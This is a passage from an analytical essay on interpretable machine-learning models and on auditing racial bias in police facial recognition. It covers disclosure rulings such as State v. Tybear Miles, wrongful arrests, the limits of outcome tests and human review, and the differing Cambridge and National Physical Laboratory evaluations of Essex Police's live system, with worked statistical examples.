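The similarity s is high when the distance between the patch and the prototype is close to zero, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. With ε at 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.05 gives a similarity of about 3.0, and a squared distance of 1 gives about 0.7. The network multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each label. During training, which doesn't require hand-labeled parts, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training picture so that a person can look at it.

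Suppose a violence detector of this kind has three prototypes for "fight", each with a weight of 1. In one frame, the similarities are 3.0 for a raised fist, 0.7 for a person falling and 3.0 for a patch of dark pavement. The total is 6.7, and almost half of it comes from the pavement. Unlike a heat map, this sum is the calculation the network used. An auditor can therefore see that the detector is using the pavement as a shortcut, and the developer can remove that prototype and test the detector again.

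But only the part of the network after the first layers is readable. A person can see that the network treated two patches as similar, but not why it gave them similar numbers. The prototype might stand for the darkness of the pavement, its texture or its wetness. *This Reads Like That* (2023), which applies the method to text, acknowledges that prototypes have shortcomings as explanations, and *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) is about explaining the prototypes themselves. An auditor may therefore still need post hoc methods, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

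The claim that interpretable models are as accurate as opaque ones also needs some qualification. Garrett and Rudin write that the interpretable system was as accurate as the black boxes. Chen and colleagues say that a single ProtoPNet is comparable in accuracy to its opaque counterpart, but that matching some of the best deep networks takes several ProtoPNets combined. Someone would then have to read the prototypes of all of them. *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022) argues that fixing the shape of the prototypes limits what such networks can express, and proposes a design that avoids the restriction.

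### Why faces are harder

ProtoPNet assigns each bird a label from a fixed set, all of which it has seen in training. A police face search has to compare strangers who were never in the training data, so the system can't store prototypes for each of them in advance.

A developer could build a face matcher that compares each part of the face separately, such as the eyes and the nose, and then adds up the scores. The investigator would see how much each part contributed to the total, but a neural network would still have to make each comparison, and its scores would be as hard to explain as before.

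The theory about chance doesn't give much support here either. Face matching depends much less on chance than predicting future arrests does, and the best networks are right far more often than any arrest predictor. That leaves more room for a complex model to beat a simple one. Garrett and Rudin themselves describe face recognition systems as mostly black boxes. Their evidence on images comes from classifying objects such as birds, which doesn't establish that an interpretable face matcher could rival the networks that NIST tests.

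A less accurate matcher could do more harm than an opaque one. If an interpretable matcher doubled the false matches for every group, being able to read its reasons would do little to make up for them. Garrett and Rudin allow for such cases, since strong evidence can override their presumption in favour of glass boxes. A police force could offer a matcher's error rates for each group as that evidence, but it is hard to see what it could offer for a threat score calculated from a person's record.

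Detectors of violence or suspicious behaviour work on images, which favours neural networks. But they sort footage into a few fixed labels, so prototypes work better for them than for face matching.

### Readable models can still be biased

The three-line rule list does not mention race, but Angelino and colleagues found that, among people who were not arrested again, both the list and COMPAS wrongly predicted an arrest much more often for Black people than for white people.

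Suppose that, among people who are not arrested again, 10% of group A and 25% of group B have more than three prior crimes on record. A rule that predicts another arrest for anyone with more than three recorded crimes will then give false positive rates of at least 10% for group A and 25% for group B. An auditor can't learn this from the rule alone and also needs those percentages. If the police recorded group B's crimes more thoroughly than group A's, the rule will reproduce that bias.

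With a readable model, an auditor knows where to look. This one has only three rules, so the auditor can easily drop the last one and recalculate both rates. Some unequal treatment is visible without any data, since the model predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record. A court can decide whether that is acceptable. By contrast, researchers have had little success working out how COMPAS weighs age and race.

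Another objection is that people may find it easier to cheat a rule they can read, but this depends on the rule. Nobody can change their age, and a defendant who lowers a New Mexico score by appearing in court has done what the state wanted. A shop detector is more vulnerable, because thieves who learn that it reacts to hoods will take theirs off, while innocent customers will keep wearing them.

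Keeping a model secret would delay thieves in learning how to evade it, but they could also work this out by watching which customers the guards stopped. If a change of clothes can defeat a detector, it was relying on weak evidence. Where secrecy serves a purpose, a court can let the defence see a model under a protective order without making it public. A New Jersey appeal court took this approach with DNA software in 2021.

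### What defendants can see

In the best-known case on COMPAS, *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use the score in sentencing even though the company kept the method secret. The court required written warnings about the tool's limits, but Garrett and Rudin object that a warning doesn't help anyone check an individual score.

Disclosure can expose serious faults. After a federal judge ordered New York City to release the code of its DNA analysis software, experts found flaws, including how it grouped people by race, and the city stopped using it. But Garrett and Rudin note that this was an ordinary program that the city had simply refused to disclose. The case is good evidence against secrecy but provides little evidence about neural networks.

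The New Jersey Supreme Court considered a case involving face recognition in June 2026. Jersey City police had searched for a murder suspect using a photograph from Instagram. The defendant, Tybear Miles, was eighth on a list of ten in one search, and pictures of him took the first five places in another. The trial judge ordered the state to hand over 13 items that an appeal court had granted in an earlier case, including the source code and a list of the facial measurements the software used.

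Fasciale (2026), writing for a unanimous court in *State v. Tybear Miles*, rejected the automatic use of that list. The state must identify the software, its version, its operator and the database, and provide the available error rates. It must also disclose how the police used the software, including any edits to the probe image and the other people the software returned. A defendant who wants the source code must show a "particularized need" for it. Miles's lawyer had told the court that the code might not help.

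Not having the source code probably harms the defence less in a face recognition case than in one involving DNA software. The code mainly describes how to run the network, and what the network learned is in the weights. A network that produces embeddings also may not produce a list of facial measurements that the defence could examine. The name and version of the software are more useful, because an expert can look up how it performed in tests on people like the defendant.

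Other courts and states differ:

- In Florida, an earlier appeal ruling held that a defendant had no right to see the other matches, according to Biometric Update's *Florida legislators schooled in biometrics as appeal court rejects other matches*.
- Maryland prosecutors must disclose the use of face recognition even if the defence doesn't ask, and courts can exclude evidence if they fail to, as JD Supra's *Facial Recognition Technology in Maryland Criminal Cases* explains.
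- In Washington, D.C., a judge said in 2026 that the police must give the court and the defence more information about the role of the face search company Clearview AI in an arrest. Biometric Update's *Judge orders disclosure of Clearview AI role in DC facial recognition arrest* describes the case.

A proposed federal rule of evidence, Rule 707, bears more directly on interpretability. It would cover AI output that a party presents at trial without an expert witness. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft under which a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. If nobody can explain the process, the court should in most cases find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. Under the draft note, courts should also ask whether the training data represents the population involved in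 the case.

But the note allows an exception that Garrett and Rudin would probably resist. An expert can make up for an unexplainable process by describing how the system was trained and showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. Garrett and Rudin reply that a black box can work well on average and still have failed in the case before the court. That is true, but a readable model that is right two thirds of the time can also fail in a given case. With a readable model, though, the defence can check the facts and arithmetic behind the score.

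The rule is not in force. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the responsible committee sent it back for revision and further study in June 2026. Even if courts adopt it, it won't cover many face searches, because police usually treat a match as a lead and prosecutors don't present it at trial. In one New York case that Garrett and Rudin describe, a detective compared the mugshot from a search with a still from the video and decided that the defendant was the thief. The prosecution did not try to introduce the software's comparison as evidence.

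## The case for auditing how the system is used

Most face searches never come up at trial, so courts see few of the mistakes they lead to. Advocates of auditing how these systems are used want auditors to examine the earlier stages, from an officer's decision to run a search to what the police do with the result. They argue that harm comes from the software, the operators, the pictures and the choice of targets together, so testing the software alone misses much of the bias.

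The Federation of American Scientists takes this view and adds that misuse of a result can matter more than a technical error. The National Physical Laboratory's figures on wrong candidates also support the view, since they changed greatly depending on which people were being searched for, even though the software stayed the same.

### From a search to an arrest

A wrongful arrest after a retrospective search takes several failures in a row. For a group g, the expected number of wrongful arrests is roughly:

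$$W_g = N_g \times \text{FPIR}_g \times r_g \times a_g$$

N is the number of searches for people who are not in the database, and multiplying it by the FPIR gives the number of searches with a false match. Of these, r is the share that a reviewer passes on to investigators, and a is the share of those that end in an arrest. The formula assumes that a false match falls on somebody from the same group as the person in the probe image, which is usually true. Here is an invented example:

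| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches for people not in the database | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | 1% | 3% |
| False matches that the reviewer passes on | 20% | 30% |
| Share of those that end in an arrest | 10% | 15% |
| Wrongful arrests | 2 | 27 |

Group B has 13.5 times as many wrongful arrests as group A, but a laboratory test would find only the threefold difference in the FPIR. If the supplier fixed the software so that both groups had an FPIR of 1%, group B would still have nine wrongful arrests, compared with two for group A.

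An auditor needs a real police force's own records to fill in these rows for it. A good search log includes the reason for each search, the probe image, the threshold and the candidates. The auditor can use the images to check whether officers follow the rules on picture quality, and whether they break them more often for one group. Review records should show how many candidates the operator rejected, and whether a second person checked the match without knowing the first person's answer. The auditor then traces whether each match led to no action, a stop, an arrest or a charge, and finds out if the police had the right person.

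Outsiders can also do some of this auditing. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) gives them a framework for judging whether police use of facial recognition in England and Wales is ethical and legal. It covers live searches, retrospective searches and searches from an officer's phone.

Live systems are also difficult to audit because they don't keep all the necessary data. According to the British government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who does not match the watchlist. This protects people's privacy, but it also means an auditor can't later work out how many people from each group walked past the camera. That number is needed to calculate each group's false alert rate, so the police would have to estimate the make-up of the crowd separately.

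### Arrests of the wrong person

By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States were tied to face recognition, mostly of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In Christopher Gatlin's case, the police searched with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. They arrested him for assault without corroborating evidence, and he spent 17 months in jail. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail, accused of bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. She could not pay her bills and lost her home.

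The software made the first mistake in these cases, but officers had good chances to catch it. They could have looked at the carjacking footage again, or asked where the grandmother was on the day of the fraud.

*With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes the same failure. The Jacksonville police treated candidates from a search as probable cause, the standard American police must meet to arrest somebody, when they should have treated them as leads to investigate.

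It has also happened in Britain. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after the software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) mentions the case in its summary of Guardian reporting.

The nine known cases are a minimum, because a case is counted only if somebody finds out that a face search led to the arrest. We also can't calculate a rate from them. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests using face recognition in their first five years with it, but nobody has checked how many of those people were innocent.

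It is also unclear from the nine worst cases how much the software contributed. Most of the victims were Black, which could be because the software gave Black people more false matches, because the police ran more searches for Black suspects, or because they took less trouble to check Black suspects' alibis. An audit of how the police use the system could distinguish between these explanations.

### Where the cameras go and whom officers scan

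The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 without tracking false alerts. Its staff confronted customers whom the software had wrongly flagged as shoplifters, and searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federation of American Scientists blames poor photographs, poor training and the decision to put the system mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. Federal regulators found higher false positive rates in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

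According to the Federal Trade Commission's complaint against Rite Aid (2023), about 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they were not. Stores in these areas were therefore about six times as likely to have the system as stores in areas where white people were the largest group. Even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone, most of the stores producing false alerts would have been in areas where white people were not the largest group, and no test of the software would have revealed this.

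In South Wales, police officers choose each person they scan. They photograph the person with a smartphone, and software called Neoface compares the picture with custody photographs and other databases. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, obtained the force's 2025 figures under freedom of information law. According to Bot Mutiny, ethnic minorities were 24% of the people scanned, 11% of those arrested in the area and about 7% of its population.

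The force scanned 271 people, including two children under ten. About 65 were from ethnic minorities, compared with about 30 if the scans had matched minorities' share of arrests and about 19 if they had matched their share of the population. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large.

Still, both comparisons are imperfect. Arrests are a poor basis for judging scans that had nothing to do with a crime. About one scan in ten was for a suspected missing person, and officers used the software about once a fortnight to identify somebody who had died. The population figure covers the whole police area. If officers made most of their scans in Cardiff, which is more diverse than the rest of the area, the gap would look smaller when compared with Cardiff's population. The best comparison would be with everyone officers stopped and could not identify. The force accepts that the figures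 "raise concerns about disproportionality" but says the number of searches is small and that each depends on its circumstances.

Neoface's error rates do not affect this gap, because the officer chooses whom to photograph before the software runs. More officers will soon make that choice. In November 2026, London's Metropolitan Police began a trial of handheld face recognition with 100 officers, according to Big Brother Watch (2026).

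### Why equal hit rates prove little

In South Wales, 48% of scans that produced a match led to an arrest, and a third led to no further action. One way to check for bias is to compare the arrest rates for ethnic minority and white people, which economists call an outcome test. If officers were scanning minorities on weaker grounds, one might expect fewer of those scans to lead to an arrest. However, the test can suggest bias where there is none and can also miss real bias.

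Suppose officers scan people from group A only if there is at least a 50% chance that they are wanted, but scan people from group B if the chance is at least 20%. In group A, they scan 100 people who each have a 60% chance of being wanted. In group B, they scan 60 people with an 80% chance and 40 people with a 30% chance:

$$\frac{60 \times 0.8 + 40 \times 0.3}{100} = 60\%$$

The hit rate is 60% for both groups, but officers scanned 40 people from group B on a level of suspicion too low for them to have scanned anyone from group A.

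Now suppose the officers use the 50% standard for everybody. They leave those 40 people alone, and group B's hit rate rises to 80%, while group A's stays at 60%. An auditor who relied on hit rates would suspect the officers of being too quick to scan group A, although they are applying the same standard to both groups.

In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017) studied 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and concluded that outcome tests can mislead in practice as well as in theory. The stops did not involve face recognition.

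Hit rates also don't measure how often innocent people in each group are scanned. If group A has 90,000 members and group B has 10,000, and officers scan 100 people from each with a hit rate of 60%, they scan 40 innocent people from each group. That is about one in 2,250 members of group A and one in 250 members of group B.

An arrest is a doubtful measure of success because the police decide whom to arrest. If they arrest people from group B on thinner evidence, group B's hit rate goes up. If officers had to write down their reason for a scan before they saw the result, an auditor could compare the reasons, including those for scans that found nothing.

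### Does a human check remove the bias?

The usual reply is that a person checks every match. The Home Office reported in its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* that the police were confident that training and established practices protected the public from the software's bias.

Human review removes errors, but removing the bias is harder. Suppose the FPIR is 1% for group A and 10% for group B, and operators reject 90% of false matches for both. The rates fall to 0.1% and 1%, but group B's is still ten times group A's. If operators reject only 80% of group B's false matches, its rate is 2%, or 20 times group A's. To make the two rates equal, operators would have to reject 99% of group B's false matches while rejecting 90% of group A's.

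There is little reason to expect reviewers to be especially careful with the groups for whom the software does worst, unless the reviewers come from those groups. Meissner and Brigham (2001), in *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces*, combined the results of 39 research articles and found that people were 1.56 times as likely to "recognise" a face they had never seen if it belonged to someone of another race. Those experiments tested memory, whereas a reviewer has both pictures on the screen, so the figure applies better to eyewitnesses than to reviewers.

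Matching photographs of strangers is hard, even with only two to compare. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications, and they made mistakes on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, so practice alone does not seem to help. Specialist facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points, which suggests that proper training and selection improve accuracy.

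Wrong candidates are also hard for people to spot, because the software searches a huge database for the most similar faces. A wrong candidate at the top of the list is therefore likely to resemble the suspect. The Federation of American Scientists points out that face recognition is often more accurate than people, and that its errors tend to come in the hard cases where people can't correct them.

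Knowing the computer's answer affects people's judgement too. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some first saw a decision about whether the faces matched. Seeing it moved their ratings by a full step on the scale, whether they thought it came from a computer or a person. They were just as good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, but they changed how much similarity they required to call a pair a match.

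The same problem can spoil the evidence that police gather afterwards. If an officer shows a witness a photograph that the software chose for its resemblance to the culprit, the witness may well agree that it is the culprit. That identification rests partly on the resemblance the software already found, so it provides less independent corroboration than it appears to. In some American cases the police have also made suggestive remarks that encouraged witnesses to confirm a match.

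The best recent evidence on actual practice comes from a November 2026 report by His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales. The Home Office had asked the inspectorate to examine retrospective facial recognition (RFR) searches after the bias in the Cognitec software became public. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), again summarising the Guardian, quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not make enough enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action.

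Operators had also submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. So the safeguards that the police were confident about did not always work. The published accounts do not give a failure rate for each ethnic group, and "a small number of cases" could mean that human review usually works. But the findings are enough to reject the claim that review reliably cancels out the software's bias, which the inspectors confirmed still exists.

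CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from a company that sells face comparison software, reports that the inspectors found police do not always log their use of the technology. This is a serious problem for auditors. If officers are less likely to log careless searches than careful ones, the log will make the force look better than it is.

British police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, though not necessarily the right person. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that only 81 of 4,006 searches, about 2%, had produced a confirmed match or lead. The two figures cover different searches, and many of the Scottish ones may have failed because the person was not in the database. Even so, a "possible match" is a poor measure of success.

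### Audits of paperwork and audits of outcomes

A thorough audit can still miss a bias if it looks only at procedures. The data protection regulator's audit of South Wales Police and Gwent Police examined how the forces govern the technology, including staff training, how long they keep personal information, and their risk assessments (ICO, 2025). These checks are sensible, but a force could pass all of them while its officers scanned ethnic minorities at more than twice their share of arrests. South Wales's own figures for 2025, the year the regulator published its audit, came from a campaign group's request.

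Computer Weekly similarly complained that the regulator noted the forces had processes in place, but gave no detail on how the forces decided whether a deployment was necessary and proportionate, or how they applied those tests when drawing up a watchlist. Those decisions determine who the software is used on.

The regulator's later report on several forces was more critical. It found that compliance "remains inconsistent overall", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, and asked for clearer records of where images come from and who receives them. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* adds that forces complied better in live use than in retrospective searches. The regulator also told the forces to check that their systems were accurate and to reduce the risk of bias,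 which means counting errors by group as well as auditing use. Both checks are needed to fill in the table above, because a laboratory can measure only the FPIR and an auditor can't get that figure from a search log.

### The police case

The police argue that a match is only a lead, and that an officer must have other grounds before making an arrest. In live use, the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* requires the officer to form reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed an offence. If officers follow this rule, an innocent person who is falsely matched may be stopped and questioned but should not be arrested.

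They also point to the results of these leads. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the technology with helping to catch thousands of dangerous criminals a year. The Federation of American Scientists reports that police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. Of the 81 useful results in the Scottish review, 24 came from a database used in child abuse investigations. A search costs little, so a 2% success rate may be well worth it for crimes that serious.

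Investigations would still have some bias without face recognition, because detectives would depend more on eyewitnesses, who are worse at recognising people of other races than people of their own. The fair comparison is between investigations with the software and investigations without it. Arrest counts don't provide that comparison, because some of the people arrested would have been caught anyway and some may have been innocent.

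Police error counts need similar care. In Western Australia, the police scanned 1,380,882 faces during a five-month live trial. They made 122 arrests as a result, and nine of the system's alerts were wrong, according to Bot Mutiny. That is about one wrong alert for every 153,000 faces. But if there were, say, 200 alerts, 4.5% of them were wrong, and this is the figure that matters to an officer deciding how to approach somebody. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

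"Only a lead" is a good rule, and the wrongful arrests mostly happened because officers broke it. But a lead has consequences even when everyone follows the rule, because detectives start to investigate a particular person. If false leads point mainly to people in one group, that group will also get most of the resulting police visits and questioning.

### The case for not deploying at all

Some campaigners think that no audit could make certain uses acceptable. Big Brother Watch (2026) argues that using live face recognition to watch the public at large "has no place in a democracy like Britain". It said this when Essex Police paused their system over accuracy and bias, after scanning 2.5 million people. The group also cites a Cambridge study that found no noticeable effect on crime. If that result holds elsewhere, the police lose much of their case for live scanning, though not for retrospective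 searches.

Bias is only part of this objection. Somebody who objects to being scanned without suspicion would object just as much to a system that scanned everybody in the street with equal accuracy. Better accuracy might even make things worse from this point of view, because the police would have fewer reasons to limit the system's use.

Privacy International (2026) wants the authorities to ask first whether they should deploy such a technology at all, or whether something less intrusive would do. It would ban technologies that pose too grave a harm. In August 2026, eight organisations, including Liberty and Race Equality First, asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt their planned use of live face recognition (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live*).

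Other demands stop short of a ban. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) describes a joint letter in which digital rights groups asked the Home Office to include minimum human rights protections in its planned law on police face recognition. Even Big Brother Watch says that if the police are going to use live scanning, the least the public can expect is that it does not discriminate by race. A force can only show this with error rates and search records for each racial group, so opponents of the technology also have reason to want the audit.

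## Do test results hold in real deployments?

People who want to audit how the police use these systems often object that laboratory error rates may not apply on the street. Essex is a good place to check this because two teams tested Essex Police's live system in 2025 and reached different conclusions.

### Two tests of one system

Essex Police began regular live scanning in August 2024, using software from the Israeli company Corsight at a match threshold of 55. Big Brother Watch accused the force of accepting the company's claims and deploying the system without testing it. The force had promised in an impact assessment to use a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep false alerts equal between groups. That figure came from a test of a different company's product, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The force also commissioned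 two studies of its own system.

Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge ran the first study, in which 188 actors walked past the cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford while officers were scanning the public. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that it was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. A news summary, *Algorithm bias halts Essex police facial recognition trial* (2026), puts the difference at 27% compared with everyone else and 31% compared with white people.

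The National Physical Laboratory ran the second study on video from 2022, in which 401 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times each, for a total of 3,988 passes. The laboratory ran the video through Corsight's software with about 180,000 faces on the watchlist, then scaled the false alert rates down to match more realistically sized watchlists.

| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
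| --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteers | 188 | 401 |
| Pictures | Live cameras in Chelmsford, 2025 | Recordings from London and Cardiff, 2022 |
| Share of people on the watchlist recognised at 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black people's chance of recognition, compared with white people's | 31% higher | 4% higher |
| Statistically significant difference between ethnic groups? | Yes | No |
| False alerts | 6 | 7 |

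The gap between 50.7% and 89.3% is much larger than the gap between ethnic groups in either study. The laboratory's test conditions favoured the software. Its watchlist portraits were taken on the same day as the walks, whereas real watchlist photographs can be years old, as Jennings (2026), an Essex detective superintendent, notes in *Equality impact assessment*. Every filming day was bright and sunny, and the team had asked volunteers not to bunch together or look down at their phones. The laboratory could also take as long as it needed to process a recording, while a live system may have to limit how many faces or video frames it processes, as the National Physical Laboratory (2023) noted when it first reported on this footage.

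On ethnicity, the two studies may disagree less than they seem to. If Black actors made a quarter of the watchlist passes in Chelmsford, the published percentages imply that the system missed about 40% of the Black actors and 54% of the white ones. In the laboratory's test, it missed 9.2% of Black volunteers and 12.4% of white ones. Both times, the system missed white people about 1.35 times as often as Black people. The difference in recognition rates was much smaller in the laboratory because the system recognised nearly everybody there.

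### When being recognised is a disadvantage

Bland calls this result a bias against Black people because a Black offender who walks past the cameras is more likely to be caught than a white one. Police usually face the opposite complaint, that face recognition works badly on Black people. If 1,000 wanted Black people and 1,000 wanted white people, all equally guilty, passed the vans, the rates above would give the police alerts for about 600 of the Black people and 460 of the white people. White offenders would be more likely to get away, and their victims less likely to see an arrest.

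Essex Police answer in *Live Facial Recognition* that the main national concern has been false alerts, and that neither study found too many of them. The laboratory also treats false alerts as generally more serious for the person affected than missed matches. Nobody has a right to escape an arrest warrant, and every alert in this comparison was correct. Watchlists also include missing people at risk of harm, who benefit from being recognised, so the same gap would disadvantage white missing people.

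The reply works for any single arrest but not for the system as a whole, since the police would still be enforcing the law more heavily against one group. Separating the two kinds of error is also harder than the force suggests. At a threshold of 40, where the laboratory had enough errors to compare, Black volunteers had both the highest recognition rate and the highest false alert rate:

| Group | On the watchlist and recognised | Not on the watchlist but set off an alert |
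| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 97.4% | 6.98% |
| Asian | 95.6% | 3.27% |
| White | 94.2% | 0.30% |

The order is the same in both columns, and the differences in both are statistically significant. The network would produce this pattern if it gave Black faces higher scores whether or not the match was correct. With a single threshold, it would then flag Black people more readily than white people.

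Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy for the recognition gap between Black and white people. According to Essex Police, the Cambridge team suggested going below 55, which would help the system recognise more of the people it misses. But on the laboratory's footage, the gap between Black and white volunteers stayed at 3 or 4 percentage points at every published threshold from 40 to 63, while the false alert rate for Black women rose from 0.83% at 55 to 2.67% at 50 and 10.24% at 40. Those rates are for the 180,000-face watchlist and would be far lower with a normal one, but a lower threshold would still have added false alerts for Black women.

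### The pause

Essex received the Cambridge results first and stopped scanning. Its last deployment before the pause was on 26 August 2025, and the public learned of the pause the following March, when the data protection regulator published an audit. In the meantime, Corsight changed the software and told the force that the change had reduced the disparity. The force's account includes no new error rates to support this claim.

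The laboratory's results arrived three months after Cambridge's. According to *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), published by the local data partnership ecda, the county's independent data ethics committee advised the police not to ignore either study and to ask both teams together why their results differed. Essex then asked Paul Taylor, the national Police Chief Scientific Adviser, which threshold to use. Taylor advised against going below 50 in normal use, and against going above 55 because the system would miss too many offenders. If the threshold moved to 51, the system would recognise 1.7% more people but raise 0.23% more false alarms, which Taylor thought was not necessarily worth it.

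The second figure appears to come from the 180,000-face watchlist. Essex's watchlist typically has about 2,300 faces, so the increase would be closer to one extra false alert per 34,000 people scanned. The advice may still have been right, because very few passers-by are on the watchlist, so the extra correct alerts would also be rare.

Essex resumed scanning in April 2026 and kept the threshold at 55.

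### Four false alerts out of six

Wilding and Booth also report that four of the six people whom the system misidentified in Chelmsford were Black, although Black people made up one in four of the sample. The Cambridge report called this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If q is the share of passes made by Black participants, and each false alert is independent of the others, the probability of four or more out of six is:

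$$P = \sum_{k=4}^{6} \binom{6}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{6-k}$$

This is 3.8% if q is 25%, and 3.2% if q is 23.8%. Statisticians conventionally call a result significant if it would arise less than 5% of the time when there is no real difference, so they would call this one significant.

But false alerts are often not independent. Someone who happens to look like a person on the watchlist may set off an alert every time they walk past. The laboratory's published rates imply that, at a threshold of 55, one Black woman caused five of the seven false alerts by setting off the system on half of her ten passes. A Black man and an Asian man caused one each.

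Those seven alerts involved only three people, two of them Black. Black volunteers were 28% of the laboratory's sample, so two or more of the three would be Black by chance about 19% of the time. Counting alerts instead of people makes the evidence of bias look much stronger. Black volunteers accounted for six of the seven alerts, and six or more would occur by chance only 0.2% of the time if the alerts were independent.

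The figure of 3 or 4% is reasonably sound if the six people in Chelmsford were six different people, but much too low if a few actors caused several alerts each. The result could also reflect the ethnic make-up of the watchlist, which Essex does not normally record.

### Not significant does not mean equal

Essex presents the laboratory's results as showing that the system is equitable at thresholds of 55, 60 and 65. The laboratory did call the software equitable at 55 and 60, and at any threshold from 61 up, but it also wrote that there were too few false alerts at 55 to reveal a difference between groups. The result at 55 is therefore not evidence that the system is unbiased at that threshold.

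The network is the same at every threshold. At thresholds of 40 and 50, the laboratory found significant differences in false alerts between groups. At 55, the false alert rate was 0.54% for Black volunteers and zero for white volunteers, but only three people triggered all the alerts, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

How large a test would be needed? Suppose the false alert rate is p for one group and 2p for another. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, a tester needs roughly this many passes from each group:

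$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 3p}{p^2} \approx \frac{23.5}{p}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of success. In practice, the tester has to run the test until there are about 24 false alerts in one group and 47 in the other. Using the laboratory's overall rates as p gives:

| Watchlist and threshold | False alert rate in the group with fewer | Passes needed from each group |
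| --- | --- | --- |
| 180,000 faces, threshold 40 | 2.93% | 800 |
| 180,000 faces, threshold 55 | 0.17% | 14,000 |
| 18,000 faces, threshold 55 | 1 in 5,700 | 134,000 |
| 1,800 faces, threshold 55 | 1 in 57,000 | 1.3 million |

The laboratory had about 1,100 passes by Black volunteers and 1,700 by white volunteers. That was enough to detect a doubling at a threshold of 40, but detecting one at 55 would have required more than eight times as many passes by Black volunteers.

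Even these numbers are too low if the same people walk past repeatedly. The standard error for the overall rate at 55 was about twice what it would have been with independent passes, so a tester would need about four times as many passes. That is 55,000 from each group, or 5,500 people walking past ten times each. With a different person on every pass, 14,000 would be enough, so recruiting more volunteers is a better use of money than having the same ones walk past again.

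The recognition rates have the same problem in a milder form. At 55, the rate for Black volunteers was 3.2 percentage points higher than for white volunteers. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be anything from about 1 point in white people's favour to 7 points in Black people's favour. The laboratory also compared all six combinations of ethnicity and sex and found no significant difference overall. But the gap between Black men, at 94.3%, and white men, at 86.5%, is about three times its standard error. Choosing the highest and lowest of six groups exaggerates the gap, but it is still just significant at the 5% level after a standard correction for the 15 possible pairs. Part of the gap may come from the filming schedule, because more Black volunteers attended on 28 July, the day with the highest recognition rate.

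Essex Police has a better argument that the risk is small. If the false alert rate for Black women is 0.83% with a watchlist of 180,000 faces, it should be about one in 12,000 with a watchlist of 1,800. National guidance suggests keeping the rate below one in 1,000. The force can reasonably claim that false alerts are rare for everybody, but the laboratory's test does not show that they are equally rare across groups.

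### What the force's own records can show

Deployments produce far more passes than any experiment, but that may not solve the problem of small samples. Jennings reports that by February 2026 the system had seen 2,586,230 faces over 76 deployments and produced 350 correct alerts and four false ones. The force's website gives the same number of deployments and false alerts but only "more than 108,000" faces.

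The conclusion depends on which total is correct. At the laboratory's rate of one in 57,000, the force should have expected about 45 false alerts from 2.6 million faces, but only about two from 108,000. Four false alerts would therefore be far fewer than expected with the larger total and slightly more with the smaller. The larger total is more plausible, because 16 deployments listed on the website average about 17,600 faces each. It would also fit the Cambridge result. If the cameras recognise fewer of the people being sought in the street than in the laboratory, they may also produce fewer high scores for everyone else.

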